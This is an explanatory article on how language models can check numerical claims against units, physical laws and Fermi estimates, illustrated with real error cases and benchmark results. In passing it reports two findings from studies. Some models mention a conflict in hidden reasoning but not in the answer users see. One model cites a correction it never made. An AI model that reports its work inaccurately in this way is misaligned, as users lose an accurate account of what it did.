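# Teaching language models to check their own claims against physical and quantitative limits

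## What a quantitative sanity check is

A quantitative sanity check is a quick test of whether a stated number could be true. It compares the number with something already known: the units it should have, a physical law, simple arithmetic, or a rough estimate reached another way. A number that fails is wrong or at least needs explaining, but passing doesn't prove that a number is right. For example, when a whole number is multiplied by nine, the digits of the result add up to a multiple of nine, so a result that breaks this rule is wrong. But 9 × 14 = 135 passes this test, even though the right answer is 126.

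Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, constantly state numbers, and often sound equally sure whether the numbers are right or wrong. Researchers can test whether a model can make a sanity check, whether it makes one without being asked, and whether doing so reduces the number of confident errors. A confident error is a wrong claim that a model states without expressing doubt, or with a stated confidence above a threshold set in the study.

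### How a fluent answer can be off by a factor of 1,000

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text. It writes numbers the same way. Some models produce 36,300 digit by digit and others in groups of up to three digits, and the unit follows as more text. The usual training objective ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 7 no more than mistaking it for a 4.

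This shows in the errors small models make. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, add short lists of numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct sum is 833, a model of this kind is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. Its wrong answers look similar to the correct sum but can be much further from it in value than the estimate of a person adding carelessly in round numbers, which tends to be close.

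A wrong unit can distort a quantity more than a wrong digit. "Five million litres" and "five million cubic metres" both read naturally, but they differ by a factor of 1,000. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) includes a problem in which a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the task is to give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Across 1,000 problems with converted units, it made 301 errors, of which 96 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The model ran in compressed form with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the other four systems tested, all open-weight (anyone can download the model), got at least 97% of the same problems right, so the failure is specific to one model under one set of conditions. A sanity check would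 still catch the carpentry error immediately, because 3,630 metres divided among 11 boards is 330 metres per board, and no tree is that tall.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible reason models have trouble with units. When models in controlled tests compared quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, separate cues from the numeral and the unit explained their answers better than converting both quantities to the same scale did.

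### A multiplication in a study of black plastic

People make the same kind of mistake, and one case from 2024 is unusually well documented. In *From e-waste to living space*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) reported flame retardants in black plastic household goods, including kitchen utensils and toys. They estimated that someone cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209. They compared this with the US reference dose, a daily amount that regulators consider unlikely to carry any health risk. The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They calculated it as 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult, and so put the intake at about 83% of the reference dose.

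But 7,000 × 60 is 420,000. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the error. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) confirmed it in their first correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, which replaced the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one that it "remains an order of magnitude lower". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the intake was about 8% of the corrected reference dose.

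A sanity check would have caught this without anyone working out the product. An adult weighs more than 10 kilograms, and ten times 7,000 is already 70,000, so 42,000 is too low whatever the exact weight. One can also work backwards by dividing 42,000 by 7,000, which gives a body weight of 6 kilograms, the weight of a baby.

The same check would have missed the study's other numerical error, an estimated intake of 34,700 nanograms a day. The first correction left that figure unchanged. A second correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, withdrew it in September 2025. The authors had misread a formula from a 2018 study of hot cooking oil. The corrected calculation is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900 nanograms a day, so the published intake was 4.4 times too high. Few people have a sense of how many nanograms of flame retardant a spatula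 sheds into a frying pan, so 34,700 looked as plausible as 7,900 would have.

Arithmetic also can't settle whether the intake estimate describes real cooking. In *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* (McGill Office for Science and Society), Schwarcz noted that the experiment soaked bits of plastic in olive oil at 160 °C for 15 minutes, which is not how people use spatulas. The researchers maintain that neither error affects their main conclusion. That seems fair for the finding that the chemicals are in the products, but not for the comparison with the reference dose, which now supports the opposite conclusion.

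### Estimates, fact checks and recalculations

A recalculation repeats the original work. Redoing 7,000 × 60 would have revealed both the mistake and the right value, which is more than a sanity check provides. But a recalculation also keeps the original assumptions, so entering the misread formula into a calculator again would have given 34,700 again.

Fact-checking a value means looking it up. In this case, that would have confirmed the official reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram without catching the error.

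Estimation means working out the value itself. The classic example is the Fermi problem, a question answered by combining rough known quantities. A sanity check often uses the same quantities, but only to test whether something is clearly wrong. A guess that is accurate to within a factor of ten is a poor estimate for most purposes, but it is enough to reject a claim that is off by a factor of 1,000. A check can therefore take a few minutes and a couple of searches, where a defensible estimate might take days. For this reason, it makes sense to run the check first and make a fuller estimate only for claims that pass it and matter enough.

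### Hard and soft constraints, false alarms and misses

Looking a number up can mislead even a careful writer. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. The figure for the residents' consumption, 5,097,946 litres a year, came from a government document. The blogger Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided that figure by the population and the days in a year and got about 0.2 litres per person per day. An adult needs 2 to 4 litres a day to stay alive, and the average Chilean gets about 180 from the municipal supply. Hao (2025) then traced the error to the document itself, which labelled figures in cubic metres as "litros". Checking the source again would have returned the same wrong number. Hao accepted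 the criticism that a sense-check would have prevented the error.

Masley's two comparisons differ in strength. A hard constraint is a rule that no true claim can break: the units on both sides of an equation must match, a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A soft constraint is a range outside which a claim is unlikely but possible. The 180 litres belong to a soft constraint, since a town that used 60 or 400 litres a head would be unusual and nothing more. The drinking minimum is very nearly hard, though not quite, because people could in principle live on bottled water. (Survey statisticians write limits of both kinds into their software as "edit rules".)

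A soft check needs a decision about how much disagreement to tolerate. If *c* is the claimed value, *e* a rough independent estimate, and *k* the factor within which one trusts the estimate, then the check flags the claim when

*c* / *e* > *k*  or  *c* / *e* < 1 / *k*.

For Cerrillos, 180 litres × 88,000 people × 365 days gives an *e* of about 5.8 billion litres a year. The claimed 5.1 million is too small by a factor of about 1,100, so it fails even with a very loose *k* of 100. The corrected figure, 5.1 billion, passes easily.

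A miss is a false claim that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a true claim that it flags as implausible. With *k* at 10, the 34,700 nanograms would have been a miss even if the checker had known the right estimate of 7,900. Lowering *k* reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Hao's corrected sentence, which says the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos", shows how a false alarm could arise. Comparing one building with 88,000 people looks like another unit error, and a checker with a rule of thumb about how much water buildings use would probably flag it. But the arithmetic is correct: Google's filing gave 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year, against 5,097,946,720 for the residents, a ratio of 1.045. Masley objects that 169 litres a second is the most the site would be allowed to draw, and that a Google site in Oregon with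 a similar permit used about 20% of its allowance. Hao keeps the figure and relies on the word "could". The claim is surprising but true of the permitted maximum, though it would be much weaker as a forecast of actual use.

When errors are rare, most of a check's warnings can be false alarms. Atta-Duncan gave the five systems the same problems in several equivalent notations, for example with 3/4 in place of 0.75, and treated disagreement among a system's answers as a warning. On this subset, where the systems were almost always right, the method raised 122 warnings, of which one was useful and 121 were false alarms.

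### Knowing, noticing, revising and stating doubt

Everyone knows that a person needs more than a glass of water a day, but the Cerrillos figure still got into print because nobody had divided it by the population. Handling such an error takes four separate abilities: knowing the relevant facts, noticing that a claim conflicts with them, revising the claim, and telling the reader what doubt remains. A model that lacks any of the first three can end up with a wrong number. The fourth determines whether the model states that number with unwarranted confidence.

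Language models can fail to use what they know even in a simple task. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, recovered the right answer from the same models more than 93% of the time. The larger GPT-4.1 got 94% in its written answers. A successful probe proves only that the information is present. Even so, a wrong answer from a small model is poor evidence that the knowledge is missing.

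A model that can point out a missing number may fail to do so once someone supplies an invented one. Madiraju (2026) showed this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* by attaching invented premises to school arithmetic problems and giving them to four open models of up to 26 billion parameters. One problem asks for a total in dollars but mentions no price. When the added premise is "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replies that it has no financial information. When the premise is "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplies by three and answers $42. Across the four models, the share of responses that pointed out the gap fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the invented premise was usable. Madiraju concedes that going along with a premise the user supplies can be perfectly reasonable, and nothing in the problems contradicted the invented prices.

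*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) had models continue partly worked solutions that the researchers had altered, and two of its transcripts show revision succeeding and failing. In one, the solution gave 10,800 seconds where the problem called for 180 minutes, which is the same duration in the wrong unit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the inconsistency, recomputed and finished correctly. In the other, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, accepted an altered value, built on it and reported 9,600 seconds as its final answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

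Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, come closest to separating all four abilities in recent models. Their questions cover facts from psychology, economics and health, plus two older question sets, but don't focus on quantities. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open-weight models. To ensure that the models knew the facts, they kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a document. They then added a document arguing for a wrong answer and asked for a choice with a short justification. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Models that flagged it were much more likely to keep the right answer, but some, most visibly Gemini and Qwen, flagged it and still adopted the wrong one. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their written reasoning,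 which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justification shown to the user.

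## Checks against physical law: units, limits and conservation

Some false claims break a law of physics. A checker can reject these without knowing the right answer or even roughly how large the quantity should be, which helps with unfamiliar quantities such as the lifetime of a subatomic particle. The usual checks are whether a result has the right units and falls within the possible range, whether mass and energy are conserved, and whether a formula behaves correctly in simple cases where the answer is obvious.

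### Units and dimensions

The units on both sides of an equation must match. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, demonstrate this with the buoyant force, the upward push of a fluid on an object in it. The formula is F = ρgV, where ρ is the density of the fluid, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V is the volume of fluid that the object displaces. Multiplying their units gives

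kg/m³ × m/s² × m³ = kg·m/s².

The cubic metres cancel, and kg·m/s² is the newton, the unit of force, so the formula passes. If someone had used the object's surface area instead of its volume, the result would have been in kg/s², which isn't a unit of force.

Exponents must be pure numbers, which gives a second test. The speed of an object falling through a thick fluid depends on e^(−t/τ), where t is time, so τ must be a time too. τ equals the object's mass in kilograms divided by a drag coefficient in kilograms per second, which does give seconds.

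Pure numbers have no units, so a units check cannot catch errors in factors such as 4π, as Hofmann and colleagues point out. In their formula for the intensity of sunlight, the Sun's power P spreads over a sphere of radius r, so the intensity is P/(4πr²). With P at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and r at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 1,400 watts per square metre. Without the 4π it comes to about 18,000, still in watts per square metre. The error shows up only when the size of the result is compared with something known. At the higher intensity, a two-square-metre solar panel that converts 20% of the light would deliver about 7,000 watts, while commercial panels of that size are rated at around 400.

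A units check also misses the error of putting the wrong quantity into a correct formula. The buoyant force on a one-litre steel ball under water is F = ρgV, where ρ is the density of the water, which gives 9.8 newtons. Someone who uses the density of steel instead gets about 77 newtons, and the units are still correct.

Checking units can catch errors that checking dimensions misses. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a unit is a standard for measuring it. When Mistral Small 4 answered "3630 meters" to the carpentry problem, it gave a length, as the question required, so a check on dimensions alone would have passed it. Carrying the units through the calculation would have caught the error, because the 3,630 was in centimetres. Software can enforce this unit tracking while a model reasons.

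### Limits on sign and range

Physical law limits many quantities. For instance, the temperature of ordinary matter is above 0 K, and nothing travels faster than light. A less obvious example is the Carnot limit, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. It equals 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. Between 600 K and 300 K the limit is 50%, so a claimed efficiency of 60% is wrong whatever the engine's design. Checking against the limit would not catch a false claim of 45% for an engine whose true efficiency is 30%.

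The checker can also get the limit wrong. In degrees Celsius the same two temperatures are 327 and 27, and using those values gives a limit of 92%, which would let almost any claim through. The checker can also apply a limit where it doesn't belong. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, because it moves heat from outdoors instead of generating it. A rule that rejects every efficiency above 100% would wrongly reject a correct figure for the heat pump.

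### Conservation of mass and energy

Suppose 10 kilograms of water flow into a tank each second and the water level stays constant. A calculation that has 6 kilograms a second leaving through one outlet and 5 through another must be wrong, because more water leaves than enters. But a calculation that gives 6 and 4 passes even if the true flows are 7 and 3, because conservation determines only the total outflow. If the tank were draining, more water would leave than enter, and a checker who overlooked this would reject a correct answer.

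A claim about energy can also pass one physical check and fail another, so passing one is no reason to skip the rest. Suppose an engine takes in 100 joules of heat at 600 K, does 90 joules of work and gives off 10 joules of waste heat at 300 K. This conserves energy, but it is impossible because the engine's 90% efficiency exceeds the Carnot limit of 50% for those temperatures.

### Special and limiting cases

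A formula that covers many situations must also give the right answer in the easy ones. For a block sliding down a slope at angle α, with friction coefficient μ, Hofmann and colleagues give the acceleration as

a = g(sin α − μ cos α).

At 90° the slope is a vertical wall. Nothing presses the block against it, so there is no friction and the block should fall freely. The formula does give a = g. If someone swaps the sine and the cosine, the units stay the same, but the acceleration at 90° becomes −μg, meaning a block released beside a wall would accelerate upwards.

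The test works only when you know the answer independently. Hofmann and colleagues note that substituting 27° into the same formula gives a number but does not check the formula, since nobody knows what the acceleration at 27° should be without measuring it.

Limiting cases can catch the wrong variable that a units check missed. As the density of the fluid around the steel ball approaches zero, the buoyant force must also approach zero. If the formula mistakenly uses the density of steel, the calculated force stays at 77 newtons even in a vacuum.

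Limiting-case checks can also miss errors. The full formula for the falling object is v = gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ), where v₀ is the starting speed. It correctly gives v₀ at t = 0 and the constant speed gτ after a long time. If the exponent were −2t/τ by mistake, the formula would still pass both tests and have the right units. The mistake shows up in the initial acceleration of an object released from rest, which must be g because there is no drag at first, but the faulty formula gives 2g. Thinking of that case takes more insight than cancelling units. In a survey by Hofmann and colleagues, 31 physicists at one university faculty judged limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis.

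### How often models get the units wrong

Unit errors made up under 2% of the mistakes in the most detailed breakdown, from *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark, published in August 2025, has 520 questions on condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), most at graduate level. The best of the 18 models tested, Grok 4, got about 29% right. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the other 17 models' errors into eight categories, leaving out Grok 4 because it didn't show its reasoning.

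Their counts add up to about 6,500 errors, of which 49 concern units or dimensions. No model made more than six of these. Wrong concepts or physical models account for 58% of the total, and mistakes in mathematics or logic for 26%. The table gives the counts for six of the models.

| Model | Concept or physical model | Mathematics or logic | Units or dimensions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
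| GPT-4o | 294 | 110 | 4 | 426 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 231 | 134 | 6 | 388 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 | 102 | 1 | 342 |
| o1 | 213 | 91 | 6 | 340 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 172 | 106 | 3 | 318 |
| o3 | 147 | 116 | 4 | 296 |

These labels are rough. GPT-4o had the reference answers, but it scored lower on the questions than ten of the other models whose errors it sorted. More importantly, the labels classify errors by what went wrong rather than by whether a check would catch them. A model that applies the wrong concept may well produce a formula that fails in a limiting case. So although GPT-4o blamed at most 2% of errors on units, physical checks as a whole might catch considerably more.

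One of the published examples shows an error that would get past nearly all of them. The question asks for the lifetime of a particle of mass M that decays into two lighter particles of mass m. The correct answer is

τ = (8πM/μ²) × 1/√(1 − 4m²/M²),

where μ here measures the strength of the interaction behind the decay. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave 32π instead of 8π. In o3's case the cause was a missing factor of 2 early in the derivation, which it then squared. The wrong answer has the right units. It also behaves correctly at the limits: the lifetime becomes infinite as the interaction vanishes, and again as the two light particles together become as heavy as the original one, so that the decay is only just possible.

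Gemini 2.5 Pro got this question right and finished by checking the units, although the prompt had asked only for a step-by-step solution. The 32π would have passed the same check.

### The same quantity in different units

Converting centimetres to metres in a question shouldn't change the answer, so checking whether it does is another way to look for unit errors. Atta-Duncan tested this in September 2026 with 3,600 short word problems, rewriting the quantities in other units or notations to make 8,600 prompts in all. The five systems were small or mid-sized open-weight models: two sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger at two levels of compression, plus GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

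The models answered 97% to almost 100% of the problems correctly in the original wording. The share they answered correctly in every version was lower, from 85% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-OSS. Most of Mistral's losses came from converted units, as in the carpentry problem, and this weakness was fairly narrow. Mistral correctly answered 98% of the converted problems about combined volume, but only 44% of those about the total length of several equal pieces.

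Fractions were harder than units for some of the other systems. The three Qwen versions lost six to eight points when a problem used a fraction such as 1/2 instead of 0.5.

An apparent sharp drop in accuracy on scientific notation was mostly a grading error. The original grading program accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, and it marked 0.5% of Mistral's answers to those problems correct. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, the figure was 99.6%. Automated checks on numbers can easily reject a correct value because of its format.

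### Grading physical plausibility separately

An answer with correct units can still be physically impossible. In *DO VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (June 2026), Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues built a grader that tests for this separately. They gave 696 university engineering problems, most of which depend on a diagram, to two models that can read images, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded each solution in eight stages, from stating the problem to the final answer.

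The grader then judged the solution as a whole, including a yes-or-no test for physical impossibility. A solution failed if, for example, an engine's efficiency exceeded the Carnot limit, more fluid left a steady flow than entered it, or an absolute temperature was negative. Failing lowered the overall score by 10%. This penalty was light compared with the one for wordiness, which could reach 50%, but the grader also deducted points for impossible results when it marked the final answer.

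On a ten-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.7. When Wasiq and colleagues removed all the whole-solution checks, Gemini's average rose to 4.75, which means the checks had cut its score by about 40%. The impossibility test can account for at most 10%, so most of the loss came from penalties for incomplete or wordy answers. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that the models often broke physical laws.

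The prompt told both models to check that their answer was physically reasonable and to comment on its size. The grader gave Gemini an average of 7.5 out of ten for its comments on the physical meaning of its results, but 4.3 for its algebra and arithmetic. A model can apparently write a sensible paragraph about a result without detecting that the calculation behind it is wrong.

Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the grader's scores and those of nine students. But the students saw the automatic score first and could change it by at most two points, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

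Their examples include one error that a physical check should catch. A solution gave an exit pressure of about 364 kilopascals for a jet of water leaving a nozzle into open air, where the pressure relative to the surrounding air has to be zero. Two other errors would be much harder to catch. One solution used a satellite's spin rate where the formula needed its total rate of rotation about the same axis. The two rates have the same units, and the resulting angular momentum was about 45% too low but still possible for a satellite. The other solution, for cooling a computer chip, used the properties of air at 25 °C, a physically possible temperature, when it should have used about 35 °C, the average of the air stream and the chip's surface.

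### What the strongest models still get wrong

By late 2026 the best models made few errors in theoretical physics, and checking units and limits can't catch most of the errors on record. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models in October on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed one. Twelve models scored above 95%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 57%.

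Weaker models mostly got the physics itself wrong. Stronger models rarely did, and their remaining errors were lost factors and signs, unusual conventions, and answers that ignored part of the instructions. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra overlooked how the problem scaled one of its fields, so its value for the square of a particle's mass was twice as large as it should have been. A unit check would not catch this error, because a factor of two has no units.

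Kimi-K3 derived the correct expression for a charge, then multiplied it by the constant e to match the usual textbook form, even though the problem was deliberately written with a different convention. Comparing a result with a familiar one is often a good sanity check, but here it led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A model can give a correct final answer without noticing its own inconsistencies. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge whether each correct answer followed from the working shown. On average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers did not, though the rate was close to zero for the strongest models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that implies a constant value of 2, then reported the correct formula, which varies with a parameter of the problem. It cited "careful sign tracking" but showed no correction.

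Results on problems with diagrams are much worse, at least for models from earlier in the year. For *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 problems from physics Olympiad training materials and tested 18 models. The best, Grok-4.2, got 33.7% right, compared with 48.5% for a group of 15 prize-winning students. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1%, although it had scored 85% on the quantum field theory problems.

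Xu and colleagues sorted 100 of Opus 4.6's wrong answers by cause. Misunderstanding the physical situation accounted for 31%, misapplying a law for 25%, algebra for 18%, unfinished derivations for 13%, misreading the geometry or the diagram for 8%, and numerical slips for 6%. None of the categories covers units, and the breakdown doesn't show how many of the answers were physically impossible. Some of the misapplied laws probably led to results that a limiting case would expose, but a model that misreads a diagram and then solves the wrong problem correctly will get an answer that obeys every law of physics.

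## Estimating an unknown quantity

Many false numbers break no law of physics, so rejecting them requires a rough estimate of the right value. The usual way to get one is the Fermi method, which splits an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to estimate and then multiplies or divides them. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting good answers from very little data.

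### The Fermi method on one question

How much of the Grand Canyon could be filled with the concrete the world produces in a year? Sentinel (2026), a project building a benchmark of such questions, published a worked solution with a source for every factor.

The first step is to settle what kind of number the answer is. Here it is a fraction without units, one volume divided by another. The next step is to look for factors that somebody has measured. Few people know the volume of the world's concrete, but the US Geological Survey publishes figures for cement, the powder that binds concrete, and builders know how much cement goes into a cubic metre. That gives

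fraction filled = cement per year ÷ cement per cubic metre of concrete ÷ volume of the canyon.

Each factor then gets a range.

| Factor | Low | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement produced in a year | 4,000 billion kg | 4,200 billion kg | US Geological Survey |
| Cement in a cubic metre of concrete | 300 kg | 400 kg | Industry standard |
| Volume of the Grand Canyon | 4.17 trillion m³ | 4.17 trillion m³ | National Park Service |

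With the middle values, 4,100 billion kilograms of cement at 350 kilograms per cubic metre of concrete makes 11.7 billion cubic metres of concrete. That would fill 0.28% of the canyon's 4.17 trillion cubic metres. The result ranges from 0.24% to 0.34% when every factor is set to the end of its range that gives the lowest or highest estimate.

This is very precise for a Fermi estimate, because somebody looked up every factor. From memory, each might be off by a factor of two, and four such factors could in the worst case put the result off by 2⁴ = 16. But some guesses will probably be too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the factors by which each guess might be off, the combined uncertainty *F* follows from

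(log *F*)² = (log *f*₁)² + (log *f*₂)² + …

For four factors of two, *F* is 4 instead of 16. This partial cancellation is a large part of why the method works.

Anyone making a Fermi estimate also leaves things out on purpose. Some cement goes into mortar, for example, so 0.28% is a little too high. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the estimator has to judge in advance which omissions won't change the order of magnitude.

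Sentinel also published an unnamed language model's attempt at the question. The model took the canyon to be about 450 km long, 15 km wide and 1.5 km deep, kept 30 to 50% of that volume to allow for the sloping walls, and estimated roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres, close to the official 4,170. For the concrete, it recalled a figure of 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year and divided by the density. It apparently confused concrete with cement, whose world output is four billion tonnes a year. Concrete is mostly sand and gravel, and the figures in the table imply an annual output of about 28 billion tonnes. The model's final estimate of around 0.05% was therefore too low by a factor of six.

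Even with every factor set to the end of its range that makes the result largest, the model's answer is 0.15%, about half the right value, so its ranges did not show the error. The model also tried to confirm its tonnage "from first principles", but it guessed 2 to 3 billion tonnes for China and the same for the rest of the world, which adds up to the figure it had started with.

### The 2021 benchmark

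*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) turned Fermi problems into a test for language models. Its REALFP dataset contains 928 questions collected from websites, quizzes and science olympiads. Each question comes with a reference answer, supporting facts and a short program that computes the answer from those facts. One question is how many litres of water a school uses each week. The supporting facts are that a week has 7 days, the school has 516 students and each student uses 18 litres a day. The program multiplies these numbers to get 65,016 litres.

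A second set, SYNTHFP, has 10,000 questions that software generated from 12 templates, such as how many of one object fit inside another. The software filled in the templates from a database of about 500 objects with their sizes, weights and speeds. Kalyan and colleagues meant SYNTHFP as easier practice for the real questions.

They based the scoring on the rules of Fermi contests. If *A* is the reference answer and *A*′ the model's answer, then

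score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(*A*′/*A*)|).

An exact match scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point. An answer that is ten times too high or too low therefore scores 0.67, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 scores 0. Scores can't go below zero, so an answer that is off by a factor of a million also scores 0.

Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, on the training questions. On the REALFP test questions, it scored at most 0.21 when it answered directly and at most 0.04 when it wrote a program that software then ran. Answering 1,000 to every question would have scored 0.22. The best system in the study, a small network that turned each question directly into a number, scored 0.32, so its answers were off by about two orders of magnitude on average.

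Missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Even when T5 received exactly the facts it needed, its best score was 0.36 on the real questions, compared with a perfect 1.00 on the synthetic ones.

A nonsensical calculation could also score well. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied "10,000 people airborne" by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090 and scored 0.98. When asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, T5 correctly divided the bucket's volume by a bean's volume, but it put the bucket at less than a hundredth of its actual size and scored zero.

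### Scores since 2021

Scores have roughly tripled since T5, though the latest one comes from an unidentified model.

| System | Year of test | Average REALFP score |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 2021 | 0.21 |
| Answering 1,000 every time | 2021 | 0.22 |
| Small network that outputs a number | 2021 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2025 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 | 0.44–0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2025 | 0.47–0.50 |
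| Unnamed "frontier" model | 2026 | 0.61 |

The three scores from 2025 come from *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, by Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues. The ranges come from using prompts with different amounts of detail. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 separate the clear, widely understood questions from the more obscure or ambiguous ones. All three models did better on the clear questions. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on those and 0.35 on the others.

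The GPT-4 figures are inconsistent. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.511 on the clear questions, 0.467 on the others and 0.466 overall. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups that make it up, so these numbers can't all come from the same run. The GPT-3.5 figures are consistent. The pattern may well be real for all three models, but the size of the gap for GPT-4 is uncertain.

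Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a web page from May of that year, gives a mean score of 0.606 over 557 questions. This score is harder to use because the page lists no authors and describes the model only as "a frontier LLM", so nobody can credit the score to a particular system or repeat the test. At most, it suggests that one model available in May 2026 did clearly better than GPT-4 Turbo.

The median score was 0.737, so half the answers were within about a factor of six of the reference. The model scored about the same on questions whose reference solution had five or more steps (0.60) as on those with one or two (0.61). Scores varied more with the size of the answer, averaging 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 for those above a billion and 0.39 for those below 1.

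In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) collected a small sample of answers to five REALFP questions from three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 30 answers from each. The table gives the median answers to four of the questions.

| Quantity | Reference | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average yearly income | $11,428 | $14,000 | $14,200 | $12,000 |
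| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1,050 billion | $278 billion |
| Petrol a car burns in its lifetime | 19,200 L | 25,000 L | 20,000 L | 37,500 L |
| Units of blood donated per day | 40,700 | 34,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |

Across the five questions, only Gemini's figure for the subway misses the reference by more than a factor of two. These results are much better than the scores on the full set, but five questions is a very small sample. The questions and their answers have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training.

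### Errors in the answer key

Some of the reference answers are wrong. Kalyan and colleagues warned that the annotators' facts "are not always fully accurate", and Liu and colleagues dropped two questions for this reason. Sentinel found a physics question whose reference solution used the wrong formula.

Even the published examples are rough. The reference solution for the number of people in the air over Europe multiplies the world total by 6.7%, about Europe's share of the world's land. This assumes that air traffic is spread evenly over land and that nobody is flying over an ocean. Another solution estimates the number of cigarettes ever smoked by multiplying a recent year's sales, 6.9 trillion, by 157 years, which assumes that people smoked just as much in the 1860s.

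Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, searched the answer key for likely errors by flagging questions on which 15 models largely agreed with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32. They flagged 29 of 529 questions (5.5%). Only four of the 29 have answers that can be verified independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

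The audit can't find smaller errors, or errors on questions where the models disagree. It would also wrongly flag a correct answer if all the models shared a misconception. Still, the errors it can find don't explain the low scores. Even if the key were wrong on all 29 flagged questions, a perfect estimator would lose at most one point on each, and its average score would fall by less than 0.06. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the flagged questions, their models' median error fell only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude.

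### Why asking the same model again helps so little

The audit was a side result of a much larger experiment, published in November 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič wanted to know whether a group of language models can estimate better than a single model, as crowds of people often estimate better than one person. They asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the 529 questions and collected 2.51 million answers. Most models answered each question about 350 times.

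Single answers were usually inaccurate. Depending on the model, 12 to 34% were within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the reference, and 30 to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. GPT-OSS-20B was the most accurate model.

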